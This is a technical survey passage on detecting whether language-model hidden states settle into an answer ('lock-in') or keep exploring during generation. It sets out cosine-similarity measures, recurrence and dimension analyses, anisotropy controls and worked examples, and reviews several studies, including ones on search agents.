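In an ordinary transformer, a fixed point of layer 5 need not be a fixed point of layer 6. Looped or recurrent-depth models avoid this problem by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. An experimenter can test directly for an attractor across depth by running the block for more rounds to see whether the state stops changing, starting it from different states, or computing the eigenvalues at the end point.

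Jones describes an earlier analysis of this kind on a small looped transformer trained for one task. It predicted how long states would linger where an attractor had just disappeared, without fitting any parameter to the observed times. It also found that, for large N, the share of inputs still unsettled after N rounds falls as 1/N², so doubling the number of rounds would leave about a quarter as many unsettled. A looped model that stops after a fixed number of rounds can therefore answer some inputs before its state has converged, even if most inputs settle quickly.

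ALBERT, an older language model, reuses one block at every layer, so it satisfies the clustering theorems' assumption of equal weights across depth. Karagodin and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of its trained value matrices and found heads whose largest eigenvalue is negative. In their theory, tokens in such heads repel each other. Training can therefore still produce heads that lack the attraction the theorems require, even when the architecture satisfies the equal-weights assumption.

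### From these results to ordinary generation

The largest gap is between clustering and commitment. Clustering means that different positions in the text get similar vectors in the same pass. If clustering were complete after the last layer, all positions would have the same vector, and the model would break down, predicting the same next token after every word. A model that has committed to the answer "Yangon" still needs a different final state to predict each of the words "Yangon", "is" and "the", so its states can keep changing while it stays committed.

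Each new token also starts again at the bottom layer, so the dynamics over depth do not continue through generation. In the simulation by Karagodin and colleagues, where one unit of time corresponds to one layer, the seven clusters were in place by time 150, but GPT-2-small has only 12 layers. Theorems about infinite depth can therefore indicate the direction of a force, but not whether a model has enough layers for it to take effect.

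Farid labels such correspondences as proved, measured or conjectured. The table below uses the same labels. Most discussion of lock-in depends on the claim in the last row.

| Correspondence | Status | Conditions or missing steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attention step is one Hopfield update | Proved | A transformer layer does not repeat the step with the same patterns |
| Tokens cluster with depth | Proved for simplified attention | Unlimited depth, no feedforward networks, restricted value matrices |
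| Clusters last for a long time | Proved in parts, measured in simulations | The explicit lifetime needs as many dimensions as tokens and no causal mask |
| Trained networks leave clusters near the output | Proved for one training step, measured in simulations of longer training | Identical symmetric attention at every layer |
| Feedback of averaged tokens has attractors | Proved for selected loops, measured in several model families | One replaceable input vector and no sampling |
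| Accumulated output can tip a model into another answer | Proved for one head, measured in a few small sets of cases | The tests do not include a push and a return |
| Hidden states hold an answer in place across tokens, independently of the text | Conjectured | None of these theorems addresses it |

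## How to measure settling and exploration with cosine similarity

Theory leaves open whether hidden states hold an answer in place while a model writes, so researchers record the states and measure how they move. Most of them use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. Papers use the term for measures that compare different pairs of states, and these measures can give conflicting results for the same run.

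### Recording the states

The easiest way to save the hidden states is to generate the text, then run the model once over the prompt and the generated text. This second pass gives every token the hidden state it had during generation, apart from rounding errors. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses this method. It starts each trajectory at the last token of the prompt, whose hidden state produces the first generated token. It stores the states in 16-bit precision and converts them to 32-bit before computing anything. For a model with 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per state, the stored states for a 1,000-token answer take up about 86 megabytes.

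The first choice is which layer's hidden states to compare. In the earliest layers, a hidden state mostly reflects which token it belongs to, so two occurrences of the same word have similar hidden states whatever the context. Later layers contain more of the context, but no layer is right for every model. It is best to save several layers and name the one for the main test in advance, since a search over many layers will usually turn up some apparent effect. Mehta and Datta (2026) searched 55 combinations of layer and step in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* and call the result they selected exploratory.

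Token position can matter even more. *Right Makes Might* (2026) compared ten answers by Qwen3-4B to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, using the last layer. At the token just before the marker that introduces the final answer, pairs of correct runs were more similar than other pairs. At the start of the final answer, all pairs had cosines close to 1, even pairs of a correct and an incorrect run. Punctuation also has an effect. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) ran a language model over written stories and found that its hidden states followed a straighter path at the ends of sentences and then made a larger move. Comparing the end of one sentence with the middle of another would therefore show a change unrelated to commitment.

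One remedy is to sample at matching positions. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) takes the state at the last token of each sentence. Another remedy is to average over a stretch of text, as *Circular Reasoning* (2026) does for whole sentences. Using stretches that don't overlap keeps shared tokens from raising the cosine between averages. When a 16-token window moves on by one token, it keeps 15 of its tokens, so the two averages would have a cosine of about 15/16, or 0.94, even if all the tokens had unrelated states of equal length.

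Every cosine needs a baseline. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* notes that two random directions in a 768-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.029. This baseline is too low for hidden states, which tend to share a common direction. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) paired tokens from ten arithmetic problems with tokens from ten unrelated exam questions, and most of the roughly 5,000 cosines were positive in every model family it examined. A better baseline compares hidden states from unrelated texts, using the same model, layer and kind of token.

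The baseline can also move during a run. *TextNCA* (2026) describes a small language model that updates its states in repeated local steps. The cosine similarity between its states for "Paris" and "France" rose from 0.48 to 0.57 over the run, but the median for random pairs rose more, from 0.22 to 0.43. The pair's margin over the baseline therefore shrank from 0.26 to 0.14, so the raw increase alone would be misleading.

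### Five cosine measures

Let h_t be the hidden state at the t-th recorded point of a run, always at the same layer. The consecutive-token cosine compares each state with the one before it:

c_t = cos(h_t, h_{t−1}).

If the researcher records one state per sentence, the same formula compares successive sentences. The cosine at a fixed lag p compares states that are p points apart:

c_t(p) = cos(h_t, h_{t−p}).

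The highest cosine with any earlier checkpoint looks for a return to any earlier state, leaving out the most recent ones:

m_t = the largest value of cos(h_t, h_s) for all s ≤ t − g,

where g is a minimum gap, such as five points. The cosine with a reference state is

r_t = cos(h_t, r),

where r may be the final state of the run or the average state from runs that gave a particular answer. Cross-run similarity compares n runs of the same input at the same point:

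S_t = the mean of cos(h_t⁽ⁱ⁾, h_t⁽ʲ⁾) over all pairs of runs i and j.

The table gives the patterns to expect if the recorded states themselves settle. A model that has committed to an answer may show none of these patterns across tokens, because each word of the answer needs a different state.

| Measure | Under lock-in | Under exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive-token cosine | Rises and stays high, unless the states cycle | Stays near the baseline or keeps dropping back to it |
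| Cosine at a fixed lag | High at every lag for a fixed state, or at the length of the cycle | Near the baseline at longer lags |
| Highest cosine with an earlier checkpoint | High, because the run revisits old states | Low while the run reaches new states |
| Cosine with a reference state | Reaches a plateau well before the end | No lasting plateau |
| Cross-run similarity | Rises as the runs approach the same state | Stays near the baseline |

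The highest cosine similarity between a state and any earlier state tends to increase with the length of the run, because each new state is compared with more earlier ones. A fair baseline takes the maximum over the same number of unrelated states.

The cosine similarity between each state and the final state always ends at 1, because the last comparison is between the final state and itself. It also rises along the way in a system with no attractor. For example, if a vector starts at zero and receives T random additions of equal size in a space with many dimensions, its cosine with the final vector after t additions is about √(t/T), which is 0.71 halfway through and 0.87 after three quarters. This random process is a sensible baseline for motion across layers, because each layer adds to the existing vector. A steady rise towards the final state is therefore not evidence of attraction, although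 an early plateau could be.

An external reference avoids the guaranteed cosine of 1, but the subject of the text can still raise the cosine. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) compared the average state of the text so far with that of the correct answer in Qwen2.5-32B. The cosine generally rose during both correct and incorrect reasoning, and barely separated the two. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) compared text embeddings and found that the first reasoning step was already very similar to the final conclusion. For the Myanmar example, subtracting the cosine with a "Yangon" reference from the cosine with a "Naypyidaw" reference would be more informative, because both references share the subject.

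Cross-run similarity is informative only if generation involves some randomness. Mehta and Datta used it to study agents that search for information, running each question ten times at a temperature of 0.5, which gives 45 pairs of runs per question. At a temperature of zero their repeated runs were identical, so the similarity would be 1 regardless of what the model was doing. Runs can also have similar states because their contexts contain the same documents.

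The mean pairwise cosine can hide a split between answers. If five runs end at (1, 0) and the other five at (0, 1), 20 pairs have a cosine of 1 and 25 have a cosine of 0. The mean is 0.44, even though every run has settled. Ten runs scattered over many directions could have the same mean, so researchers should look at all the pairwise values, which would form two groups, at 0 and 1, if the runs had split between two answers.

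### Two worked examples

Consider a run with four recorded states, each of length 1.

| State | Consecutive cosine | Lag-two cosine | Cosine with the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | | | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | | 0.64 |
| (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0 | 0.96 |
| (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1 |

The consecutive cosines are 0.6, 0.48 and 0.96, so the state turns by 53 degrees, then 61, then only 16. The small last turn suggests settling, but it is only one step. If the fifth state were (1, 0, 0), the next cosine would be 0, a 90-degree turn.

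Even a long series of high cosines between consecutive states would not be enough to show settling. If the state turns by 16 degrees at every step, always in the same direction, each consecutive cosine is 0.96, yet after six steps the state is at slightly more than a right angle to where it started. This slow drift shows up in the cosines at longer lags, which would also be high if the run had settled.

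The second example alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every consecutive cosine is 0, the same as for a run that moves in a completely new direction at every step, so a plot of consecutive cosines alone would not reveal the two-step loop. The lag-two cosine would reveal it, because it is always 1. The highest earlier cosine is also 1 from the third state onwards if the minimum gap is at most two.

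Sampling can cause the opposite mistake. A researcher who saved every second token of this run would record (1, 0) each time, get a consecutive cosine of 1, and conclude that the state had stopped moving. A loop in real text may be as long as a paragraph, so the test has to cover lags up to the longest plausible repetition.

*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) applies a strict version of the lag test to models that repeatedly update one internal state. The relative difference between states p steps apart must stay below a fixed tolerance for 16 comparisons in a row. Some nearly stationary states gave wrong answers, and some runs gave a correct answer while their state was still changing.

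### Spread, recurrence and sensitivity

Cosines compare states in pairs. The participation ratio measures how many directions a whole set of states spreads over. The researcher subtracts the mean state, computes the covariance matrix of what is left, and takes its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which give the variance along independent directions. Then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Eigenvalues of (1, 1, 1) give 9/3 = 3, because the states spread equally over three directions. Eigenvalues of (10, 0.1, 0.1) give 104.04/100.02, or about 1.04, because nearly all the variance lies along one direction.

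The participation ratio depends on how variance is distributed across directions, not on how large the variance is. A low ratio can therefore occur when the state hasn't settled. The ratio is exactly 1 for the two-step loop and for a state that moves along a straight line forever. A high ratio can also occur when the state hardly moves, as with eigenvalues of (0.001, 0.001, 0.001), which give a ratio of 3. Reports should include the total variance with the ratio, and should compare windows with equal numbers of states, because 16 states can spread over at most 15 directions.

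*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) uses a related measure, the entropy of the eigenvalues, to study models that read a blend of several tokens at each step instead of one. Blending generally gave a wider spread, but the spread was unusually large on the task where blending performed worst, which the paper takes as a possible sign of confusion. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates dimension from the distances between each state and its 20 nearest neighbours. It pools states from 50 questions, so the estimate shows how compact a layer's states are overall but not whether any one run has settled.

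A recurrence plot shows when a run returns to an earlier state. It is a square grid with a mark at position (i, j) if the states at times i and j are closer than a threshold ε. *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026), a paper on human movement, explains the usual summary numbers. The recurrence rate is the share of the grid that has marks. Determinism is the share of marks on diagonal lines, which appear when the run repeats a stretch of its earlier path. Laminarity is the share of marks on vertical lines, which appear when the state stays in one place.

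Determinism and laminarity are both needed to tell a state that has stopped moving from one that is looping. A state that stops moving fills the whole grid, so both measures are high. The two-step loop fills every second diagonal and has no vertical lines, so its determinism is high and its laminarity is zero. Farid reports long diagonal lines for a repetition loop in GPT-2, with determinism falling as the temperature rises.

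These numbers depend on two settings, the exclusion window and the threshold ε. Neighbouring states are often close simply because they are neighbours, so the analysis should ignore marks near the main diagonal. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) does this with an exclusion window of three steps when it analyses text written by a group of model agents. It also chooses ε so that exactly a tenth of the grid has marks. This makes texts easier to compare, but a run confined to a tiny region then gets as many marks as one that wanders widely. Papers should report ε because such runs still differ in it.

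Sensitivity is a matter of what happens to two runs that start close together. If their distance d(t) grows or shrinks exponentially, then

d(t) ≈ d(0) exp(λt),

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. (It has nothing to do with the eigenvalues above.) A positive exponent means that small differences grow, and if the states also remain within bounds without repeating, the system is chaotic. For the map tanh(2x), the exponent is 0.69 near zero and about −1.8 near the attractor at 0.9575. A positive value for a language model would suggest exploration, provided that the two runs are still reading the same text.

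### Divergence and recurrence in chain-of-thought generation

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) applied most of these tools to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They added a tiny random vector to a prompt's embeddings, generated text greedily from both the original and altered versions, and tracked the cosine distance (1 − cos) between the two runs. Distances between single-token states were noisy, so they used windows of 16 tokens.

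About 90 per cent of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs produced identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states could even shrink. Then the small difference changed which token scored highest, the texts diverged, and the distance jumped to its maximum range. Exponential curves fitted this growth poorly because it came in jumps, so Jaca and colleagues also counted the tokens before the two runs first differed.

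The jump shows that the text is sensitive to tiny changes, which they see as evidence of chaos, but it can happen without chaotic hidden states. When two tokens are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small difference in scores can change which one greedy decoding picks, and from then on the runs have different inputs. While the text was the same, the distance often shrank, which fits the rereading explanation better.

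A further experiment limited how far back each token could attend. When tokens could attend only to themselves, the runs never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost at once. At intermediate lengths, once identical text had filled the window and the altered prompt was out of reach, the runs stayed together for as long as the experiment lasted. With windows long enough to keep the prompt within reach, they eventually separated.

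Jaca and colleagues seem right to conclude that attention carries the disturbance forward. The intermediate case also shows that the model needed continued access to the altered prompt. Any trace of the disturbance left in the states of the generated tokens was too weak to change a single word. This looks more like the toy map x' = u than like one that retains its past inputs.

They also followed the disturbance across layers. It grew in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original push, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. There was no sign of a threshold at this scale, so the experiment doesn't locate a boundary between basins, which would take much larger pushes.

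After the first layer, the recurrence plots consisted mainly of isolated points, as they would for random data. After the last layer, they contained many short diagonal lines, which means that stretches of the run resembled each other for a while and then diverged. They also contained blocks, where the state stayed within one region before moving abruptly to another. Of these patterns, the blocks most resemble metastable states. But the moves between blocks often coincided with changes of subject in the text, and the most regular patterns came from numbered lists and repeated templates, so the plots could look the same if the states simply followed the words.

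Jaca and colleagues estimated dimension from C(ε), the share of pairs of states closer than ε. If C(ε) grows in proportion to ε^D, then D is the correlation dimension, which is 1 for points along a line and 2 for points on a surface. States after the first layer resembled random vectors, apart from repeated tokens, while states after the last layer had a dimension far below the 1,536 available. The estimate depended on the choice of distance, and they treat it as a rough indicator. Their formula also counts pairs of neighbouring tokens, whose similarity can make the dimension look lower than it is. When they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of decoding greedily, the pattern in the last layer broke down.

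The results on recurrence and dimension, and most of those on divergence, come from this one model. Jaca and colleagues repeated the analysis across layers in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct and mention qualitatively similar behaviour in a second model when they limited how far back tokens could attend.

### What cosine discards

Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can stay constant while a state changes a great deal. The map tanh(2x) is an extreme case because its state is a single number, and any two numbers with the same sign have a cosine of exactly 1. Cosine similarity therefore can't detect the state's rise from 0.1 to the attractor at 0.9575, or its recovery from a push of 0.3.

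The relative update size restores the missing information. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines it for successive layers as

u = |h' − h| / |h|.

If q is the ratio of the new state's length to the old one's, the relative update u satisfies u² = 1 + q² − 2q cos(h, h'). A state that doubles in length without turning has a cosine of 1 and a relative update of 1, so the change is as large as the original state. In *TextNCA*, the cosine between successive states rises within each stage of processing, but the updates never shrink to zero, and the paper concludes that the model isn't simply converging to a fixed point.

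Transformers normalise a hidden state before each attention operation or small network uses it, and Jaca and colleagues give this as a reason why cosine suits hidden states. But each layer adds its output to the state as it was before normalisation, so a longer state is harder to redirect. For example, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns a state of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a state of length 10 by less than 6. This difference matters for lock-in, and the cosine between two recorded states doesn't measure it.

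Raw cosines can also fail to distinguish systems that behave differently. *MetaState* (2026) adds a memory to two models that write by repeatedly refining a whole text. Without the memory, the cosine between successive steps was about 0.975 in one model and 0.977 in the other, yet the added memory was much more active in the second.

Step size alone doesn't show whether a large step continues the recent path or departs from it, so a run that moves in a constant direction and one that keeps changing direction may have equal step sizes. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* draws a line through the states of the last three words and measures how far the next state lands from it. In GPT-2, this deviation had a correlation of only 0.16 with step size. People read faster at words with large steps and slower at words that departed from the line.

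*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of distance with cosine. Furuya and Tanimura examined five models trained to reason at length and two that were not, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. They measured the straight-line distance between the states of successive tokens and between successive layers, and tested whether these distances were larger in runs that reached the correct answer. Their combined score averages the distances between tokens, giving most weight to the layers where the current token's state changes most.

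Furuya and Tanimura report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An uninformative score gets 0.5. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the combined score reached 0.82, 0.84 and 0.81 for three sizes of Qwen3. The plain distance between tokens did about as well, but the cosine between tokens scored 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16. They conclude that the signal lies mainly in how far the states move and less in their direction.

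This conclusion is too strong. An AUROC of 0.16 is a strong signal in the opposite direction, because correct runs had the lower cosine 84 per cent of the time. This reversal is expected, since cosine measures similarity while distance measures change. Reversing the cosine's sign changes each AUROC to 1 minus its original value and makes the comparison with distance fair.

| Model and task | Distance between tokens | Cosine as reported | Cosine with its sign reversed |
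|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions. Across all five tasks, distance beats the reversed cosine by at most 0.07 in the Qwen3 models, and on GSM8K the cosine is slightly ahead. So vector length adds some information, but the angle alone captures most of the signal.

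In the last two rows, from models without training in long reasoning, the cosine predicts correctness better than distance as reported, though again the main difference is the sign. Successive states were more similar in correct runs than in incorrect ones for these models, but less similar for Qwen3. A high consecutive-token cosine therefore has no fixed relationship with correctness, and researchers can't use it to pick out correct answers unless they know the direction of the relationship in the model they are studying.

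The combined score gives so much weight to the layer with the largest change that, in practice, it measures the movement between tokens at one layer per token. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.7771 both with the standard weights and with all the weight on that single layer. With equal weights for all layers, it was 0.7248.

Response length is the main alternative explanation for these predictions, since Qwen3 tends to write less when it gets a problem right. On GSM8K, the number of tokens alone reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83, as good as the combined score. Furuya and Tanimura grouped Qwen3-4B's answers to MATH-500 by length and found that their score still predicted correctness within the groups, which suggests that it captures more than length. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that trajectory statistics not corrected for length mixed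 the effect of difficulty with the mechanical effect of longer answers in programming, mathematics and logic tasks. Any comparison of settling between easy and hard questions therefore needs to correct for length.

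## What makes cosine high without lock-in, and how to rule it out

In many language models, hidden states from unrelated texts have cosines above 0.9, so a cosine of 0.95 between two states may be only weak evidence of lock-in. Shared words, punctuation and retrieved documents can also raise the cosine between states that have not settled, and these causes need different controls.

### A component that all states share

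Suppose two hidden states share only a component of length 3. Each also has its own component of length 1, at right angles to the shared component and to the other state's own component. In coordinates, the states are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their dot product is 9 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 0.9. Subtracting the shared component leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

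The shared component also compresses the range of cosines. If the states' own components have a cosine of ρ, the full states have a cosine of (9 + ρ)/10. The full cosine is then 1 when the states' own components are identical, 0.9 when they are unrelated, and 0.8 when they are opposite. A rise from 0.95 to 0.97, which looks negligible on a plot, means that the cosine between the states' own components rose from 0.5 to 0.7.

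A shared component that grows during a run can look like settling. If it grows from length 1 to length 3 while the two states' own components stay at length 1 and at right angles to it and to each other, the cosine between the states rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though their own components are no more similar than before.

Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to share a common direction. Researchers usually measure it as the average cosine between random pairs of states. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) used 5,000 random pairs from texts in ten languages and found averages of 0.90 in XGLM-4.5B, 0.95 in BLOOM-7.1B, and 0.99 in OPT-6.7B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-8B. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) found averages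 between 0.74 and 0.98 across all layers of three models trained on computer code.

Anisotropy can arise without training. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found it in models that read single characters and in most of the speech and vision transformers they examined. They also passed random embeddings through a transformer block with untrained weights and found that the outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs were. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control, since any similarity that appears there can't reflect a commitment the model has learned to make. Similarity that appears only in the trained model may still not reflect commitment, because training also adds a lot of unrelated anisotropy.

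The usual remedy is centring, which subtracts the average state before computing the cosine. The average should come from other texts, recorded at the same layer and kind of token. If a run settles early and stays at one state, its own average is close to that state, and subtracting it removes the evidence of lock-in. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) took a similar precaution with a distance measure that depends on how states vary. It estimated this variation from separate sentences, and the main ordering of its results did not change.

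Centring can also reveal differences that raw measures hide. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* reports that straight-line distances between prompts generally grew with depth, whether the prompts were meaningful, unrelated or made of random tokens. The distances grew mostly because all the state vectors got longer. Topic differences appeared only in the centred cosine.

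### A few dominant dimensions

Centring removes a constant component but not one that varies a lot. Suppose one coordinate is +10 in half of all states and −10 in the other half, so its average is zero and centring does not change it. If two states have the same sign in that coordinate, and the rest of each state is a unit vector at right angles to the other's, their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the signs differ, the cosine is about −0.99, so the measure depends almost entirely on the sign of one coordinate.

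In real models, a few dimensions can contribute most of the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed in four older models. In the last layer of GPT-2, random pairs had an average cosine of 0.885, and three dimensions contributed 97 per cent of it. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed about 99 per cent. When they deleted one dimension from the eleventh layer of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones, so the deletion largely changed which pairs counted as similar.

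When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant dimensions to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted word probabilities changed very little. A rising cosine could therefore track a quantity that barely affects what the model writes next. Small angles can also matter. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) shows that cosine is a poor guide to how much performance a model loses when a layer is removed.

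Standardising subtracts the average, as centring does, and then divides each dimension by its standard deviation so that no dimension dominates because of its scale. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human judgements of word pairs, and standardising worked best. Centring alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary too much.

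Two models with the same average cosine between random pairs can need different corrections. In the data of Holmström and colleagues, OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have an average of 0.99, but 98 per cent of the variance was spread over 3,477 directions in OPT-6.7B and only two in Qwen3-8B. Centring should therefore remove much of the excess similarity in OPT-6.7B, while in Qwen3-8B the centred cosine would still depend mainly on two directions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) supports reporting how concentrated the variance is alongside the average cosine. Across nineteen text encoders, the share of variance in the largest single coordinate had a correlation of 0.95 with how much other measures improved on cosine, compared with 0.69 for the average random-pair cosine. Removing the ten directions with the most variance reduced this improvement, and the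 effect was specific to those directions.

Deleting dominant directions can remove useful information. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds outlier dimensions in the last layer of many modern models and concludes that they help the model predict frequent words. A signal of commitment might partly lie in such dimensions, so an effect that disappears after standardising isn't necessarily an artefact. Its disappearance does mean that a few dimensions produced it, and the researcher should find out what they respond to.

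### Tokens, positions and boundaries

Some positions have nearly the same hidden state in every text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found that pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions. The dimensions that contribute most to cosine also took distinctive values at full stops.

More recent models have an extreme version of this. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes "massive activations", values in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models that often exceed typical ones by several orders of magnitude. Normalisation turns the hidden states of tokens that have them into nearly constant vectors. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the hidden state of such a token points in almost the same direction across layers and inputs. The hidden states of two runs at such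 a token would therefore have a cosine near 1, even if one run were about chemistry and the other about football.

Experimenters often record states at these tokens. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists the first token, newlines, full stops, commas and function words such as "the" and "of" among the positions that later tokens attend to most. An agent's step or a line of reasoning usually ends in a newline, a full stop or a fixed marker from the chat template, so recording the state at the last token of each step can select the least informative states in the text.

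The control is to measure the same token in unrelated texts. If full stops in two runs have a cosine of 0.97 and full stops from unrelated texts average 0.96, only 0.01 is left to explain. Repeating the measurement at a nearby content word shows whether the effect depends on the punctuation.

A baseline should include the spread of cosines as well as their average, because the spread shows how unusual a given value is. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) studies cases where one layer's contribution to the residual stream partly reverses the previous layer's, and counts a cosine below −0.1 as a reversal. For comparison, it measures cosines between contributions from different tokens. These average almost zero with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations out. It would seem to be about six if the baseline were random directions in the model's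 4,096 dimensions, because their cosines vary less.

### Shared text, order and length

Consecutive tokens have almost the same context. For example, the contexts of the 1,000th and 1,001st tokens share 1,000 tokens. The cosine between neighbours may therefore be high in any coherent text, including text that the model reads but didn't generate. Running the model over human prose on the same subject gives a baseline.

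Shuffling tests whether the order of the states matters. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* divides runs into regimes, stretches in which the state follows one rule, and then repeats the analysis with the recorded states in random order. After shuffling, the regimes were shorter and the fitted rules predicted the next state worse than a single linear rule did, though they had predicted it better in the original order. If the average cosine between neighbours stays high after shuffling, it must reflect something common to the whole run, such as its topic. If it falls, that explanation is ruled out, but slow drift could still be making neighbouring states similar.

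Another form of the control shuffles the text and runs the model again. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) did this with the sentences of a chain of reasoning, using Qwen3-0.6B. The similarity between states stayed high after shuffling, because topic and language largely determine it, but the similarity between the changes from one state to the next dropped sharply. Comparing changes also removes any constant component the states share, because it cancels out when one state is subtracted from the next.

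Text length can also shift cosines. Diera and colleagues averaged hidden states over whole programs and compared them with English descriptions. In one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming language's similarity to English and the typical length of its programs had a rank correlation of magnitude 0.96. They therefore kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the difference in average length between languages from sixfold to 1.6-fold. When matching lengths would discard too many runs, researchers can instead fit the statistic as a function of length and analyse the residuals, as *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* does.

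A difference between "committed" and "exploring" runs may also come from the prompts. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to distinguish three kinds of reasoning in the hidden states of Qwen3-14B. The probes were right every time, but their accuracy fell to chance after Sahoo and colleagues removed whatever could be predicted from the question's source, the number of answer options and the response length.

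This fall in accuracy proves less than the paper's title claims. Each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the source also removed the label, and accuracy had to collapse whether the probes had detected format or reasoning. A better test would take each kind of reasoning from several benchmarks, train the probes on some and test them on the others. Likewise, a commitment threshold or direction found on one set of prompts should be tested on prompts of a different form.

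### Search agents that converge

Mehta and Datta's study of search agents shows how these controls can affect a promising result. At each step, their agent, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, and reads the result. They gave it 100 questions from HotpotQA. The 50 labelled easy were comparisons with a yes-or-no answer, and the 50 labelled hard needed at least two retrievals. They ran the agent ten times on each question and got 988 usable runs.

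They computed the cross-run similarity at layer 40 of 80, at the last token the model wrote in step 4. It is intended to measure what they call "representational commitment". They compared it with the coefficient of variation of run length, which is the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. If half the runs take four steps and half take six, the coefficient is 0.2.

Among the 94 questions with enough data, those whose runs had more similar states at step 4 tended to have more uniform run lengths. The correlation between similarity and the spread of lengths was −0.35, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.51 to −0.16, so similarity accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in spread between questions. The result held after correction for the search over steps and layers that had produced it. There was no negative association in the first two steps.

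| Model and task | Step and layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, HotpotQA | Step 4, layer 40 | −0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, HotpotQA | Step 4, layer 64 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B, HotpotQA | Step 4, layer 16 | −0.36 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B, HotpotQA | Step 5, layer 16 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, StrategyQA | Step 3, layer 72 | −0.83 |

This test used 50 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several implicit steps of reasoning. Before the replications, Mehta and Datta specified the expected sign of the correlation but not the layer or step at which it would be strongest, so the correlations in the table are somewhat inflated. The choice of layer made little difference on StrategyQA, where every recorded layer from 8 to 80 gave a correlation of −0.72 or stronger.

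On HotpotQA, the effect in Llama appeared only on the easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on the hard ones. There were only 44 hard questions, so the 95 per cent interval for their correlation is wide, from about −0.32 to 0.28. A modest effect is therefore still possible on the hard questions, but not one as strong as on the easy questions. Hard questions are presumably the most important ones for detecting agents that settle too early.

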